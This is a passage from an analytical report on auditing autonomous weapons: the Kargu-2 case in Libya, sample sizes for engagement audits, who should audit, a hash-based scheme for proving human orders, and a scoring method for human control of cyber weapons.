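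Suppose the program generates the explanation that the munition attacked because the pulse pattern matched that of a military radar. The auditor can change the pulse pattern in the recording and replay it. If the score stays at 0.86 and falls only when she weakens the signal, the munition was responding to signal strength. Engineers who trusted the explanation would have corrected the pulse profile and left the fault in place. Such tests can miss causes that depend on several features at once, but they are run on the software that made the decision.

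### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported on fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and forces allied to the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. Among the autonomous systems it included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives on its target. An operator can fly the Kargu-2, or it can steer itself using machine vision. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. Several news outlets suggested that autonomous weapons might have hunted people for the first time.

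The Panel found that Turkey had transferred Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the arms embargo, and it listed them as loitering munitions. It did not give the date, place and target of any particular Kargu-2 attack, or state that one had taken place without an operator's involvement. The word "or" in its account leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and Haftar's forces also faced howitzers and rocket launchers. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone. An article in The Verge, reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces in general, but in the Panel's text it refers to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

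The Panel's account of the fighting drew on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, think-tank research, its own analysis and social media. Turkey had not given it detailed answers about arms supplies. The Panel's job was to trace embargo violations, which did not require it to establish what mode a drone was in. Observers could not have told the mode by watching either. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". The Panel's word "find" suggests that the weapons searched for their own targets, so an autonomous attack is possible. To confirm one, investigators would need to know the drone's mode, the state of its link to the operator and any commands the operator sent for a specific strike.

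### How many engagements to review

Even auditors with good records seldom have time to replay every engagement. If 5 per cent of engagements are faulty and an auditor reviews 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.79

or 79 per cent. About one such audit in five would therefore find nothing. After a clean sample of 30, the fault rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, by the same 3/n rule that testers use. The auditor would need 59 engagements for a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault.

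The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she reviews. If she misses half of them, perhaps because nobody knows what the munition hit, the 79 per cent falls to 53 per cent.

Auditing a sample of recorded engagements assumes that faulty engagements are as likely as others to have records. Suppose 50 of 1,000 engagements are faulty, but jamming has left 400 without usable records, including 44 of the faulty ones. The remaining 600 include 6 faulty engagements, so a random sample of 30 has about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one. Auditors should therefore report how many records are missing and under what conditions, and investigate some of those cases by other means.

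Auditors can select engagements that look suspicious. This finds more faults per review, but the share of faults among suspicious cases is a poor estimate of the overall rate. Auditors need a random sample to estimate that rate, as well as targeted reviews to find out what causes the faults.

Mass-produced machines share their flaws, as Keeley points out, so a single confirmed fault is a reason to search all the logs for similar cases. If one munition attacked a particular model of weather radar, investigators would need to know what every other munition did when it encountered that model. The logs therefore need to include the candidate targets that munitions rejected.

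### Changing the forecast

Suppose the munition made 2 wrong strikes in 100 test sorties, and an audit of 30 combat sorties finds 3 more. Pooling them gives 5 in 130, or 3.8 per cent, up from 2 per cent. If analysts think test conditions only loosely resembled combat, they might count each test sortie as half a combat sortie, which gives (1 + 3) / (50 + 30), or 5 per cent.

A commander learns more from where the errors happened. For example, all three wrong strikes might have hit the same model of weather radar, which was within reach on only 6 of the 30 combat sorties. The munition would then have failed on half of those 6 sorties and on none of the other 24. In that case, the state should immediately withdraw its approval for areas with that radar, even though six sorties give only a rough estimate. It can keep the approval for other areas, but 24 sorties without a failure do not show that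 the munition is safe there, since they are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent.

If engineers then correct the receiver, the audited sorties are evidence about an older version. The approval should stay withdrawn until new tests include that radar, and legal reviewers should see the results. Keeley warns that expensive audits will happen less often, which means approvals will stay out of date for longer.

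### Who should do the auditing?

A military's own investigators have the best access to logs, crews and code, but they are judging their own organisation. After the Tornado shoot-down in 2003, a British board of inquiry investigated the deaths of the British airmen and identified more causes than US Central Command did. Both inquiries were military, so an investigator's stake in the findings may matter as much as whether they are a civilian.

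Parliaments can demand documents and cut budgets, but few members can assess software, so they depend on specialist staff such as those of the US Government Accountability Office. The public may never see what parliaments learn in closed sessions. Independent experts have the skills but often need the owner's permission to investigate. METR and Redwood Research, for example, worked at OpenAI's own offices when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. International investigators have the widest formal authority, but the UN Panel in Libya did not receive most of the records it asked for.

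Governments have a legitimate reason to keep the munition's profile and threshold secret, because an enemy who learns them can disguise its radars or build a decoy. Commercial secrecy is harder to defend, particularly when the supplier withholds code from the military that has to answer for the strike. A compromise is to let auditors run the exact software version used in the strike on signals of their choice without seeing the code. They could then establish whether a different threshold would have prevented the strike, but might be unable to locate a programming error. For this to work, the purchase contract has to require the supplier to keep every version it releases.

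*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would link each autonomous system, including weapons, to an identified legal person. The registry would help auditors find out who was responsible for a munition, but not why it attacked.

### Proving that a person gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed a way for international inspectors to check human control without seeing military secrets straight away. It was meant for a possible treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The same drone could be either, depending on its software. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden autonomous mode by reading the code, and *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that a state could load different code after they left. Inspectors would therefore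 check attacks that have already happened.

For each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A sealed device with a public design, called a glass box, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the order. A second glass box on the weapon would store the time of firing, a hash of the weapon's data, and a copy of the code from the control station. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack.

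Months after an attack, the inspectors could ask for its full record, either at random or because they are suspicious. If the record's hash matches the one they already hold, nobody has changed the record, and it should show the order coming before the firing. Altmann suggests that grounds for suspicion could include reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

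The scheme would make it hard to invent a human order after an attack. It would be less effective against a state that staged the order at the time, for example by having software choose the target while somebody sat at the controls. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command was the act of a particular person. A state could also use weapons it had never registered. Even a genuine order may involve very little judgement. The record of the operator who approved forty attacks in a row would pass the hash check, though inspectors who watched it would at least see how little information she had and how fast she decided.

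A weapon that destroys itself has to send its data to the control station before the attack. The radar-hunting munition could not do this without a link, and if it chose its own target, there would be no order to verify. Altmann says that the rules for such weapons and the possibilities for cheating still need study, but that the technology is cheap and mostly exists. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

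### Scoring oversight

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, try to express human control as a number. They score a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that uses it can understand, predict, override and audit it, and on how much time there is to intervene. The total is

0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

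A weapon passes if its total score reaches a threshold, which rises with the probability that its most civilian-like target is civilian. The threshold is 0.875 when that probability is 85 per cent, and 0.98 when it is 100 per cent. Eleven operations that governments or security firms have attributed to states, including the Stuxnet and NotPetya attacks, scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with logged actions and a kill switch scored 0.91, enough to pass at 85 per cent but not at 100 per cent.

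Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative, since they did not derive them from data or a panel of experts. The ranking does not depend on the weights, because the imaginary system's lowest score in any category is above the highest score of any real operation. The individual scores matter more than the weights. When three copies of a language model applied the same criteria, their scores were similar, and every real operation got a lower score. But the imaginary system got only 0.80 to 0.82, which turned the only pass into a fail. The similarity of the copies' scores is weak evidence that the criteria are sound, because copies of one model tend to share its mistakes.

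Secrecy also distorts the results. When public reports do not mention a safeguard, the weapon gets the lower score, so a secret abort system is treated as if it did not exist. Nayak and colleagues say this works against their finding that every real operation fails, but lower scores make failure more likely. The threshold also fits poorly with the law, because a system could pass even when its target is 85 per cent likely to be civilian, while attackers must presume that a doubtful target is civilian. The paper warns that passing does not certify compliance.

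Adding the scores together can also hide a weak override. Suppose the radar-hunting munition has a data link that may fail and scores 1 for understanding, 0.5 for prediction, 0.5 for override, 0.1 for time and 0 for audit, because its log does not survive. Its total is 0.535. A log that survived and was open to outside reviewers would raise the total to 0.635. A better abort system would have to raise the override score from 0.5 to 0.83 to produce the same gain. The log would help prevent later mistakes, but operators could not use it to call off the dive on the weather radar. Nayak and colleagues recognise this problem and therefore also require a minimum score in each category. Those minimums would be more useful to an auditor than the total, because they show which safeguard is missing.
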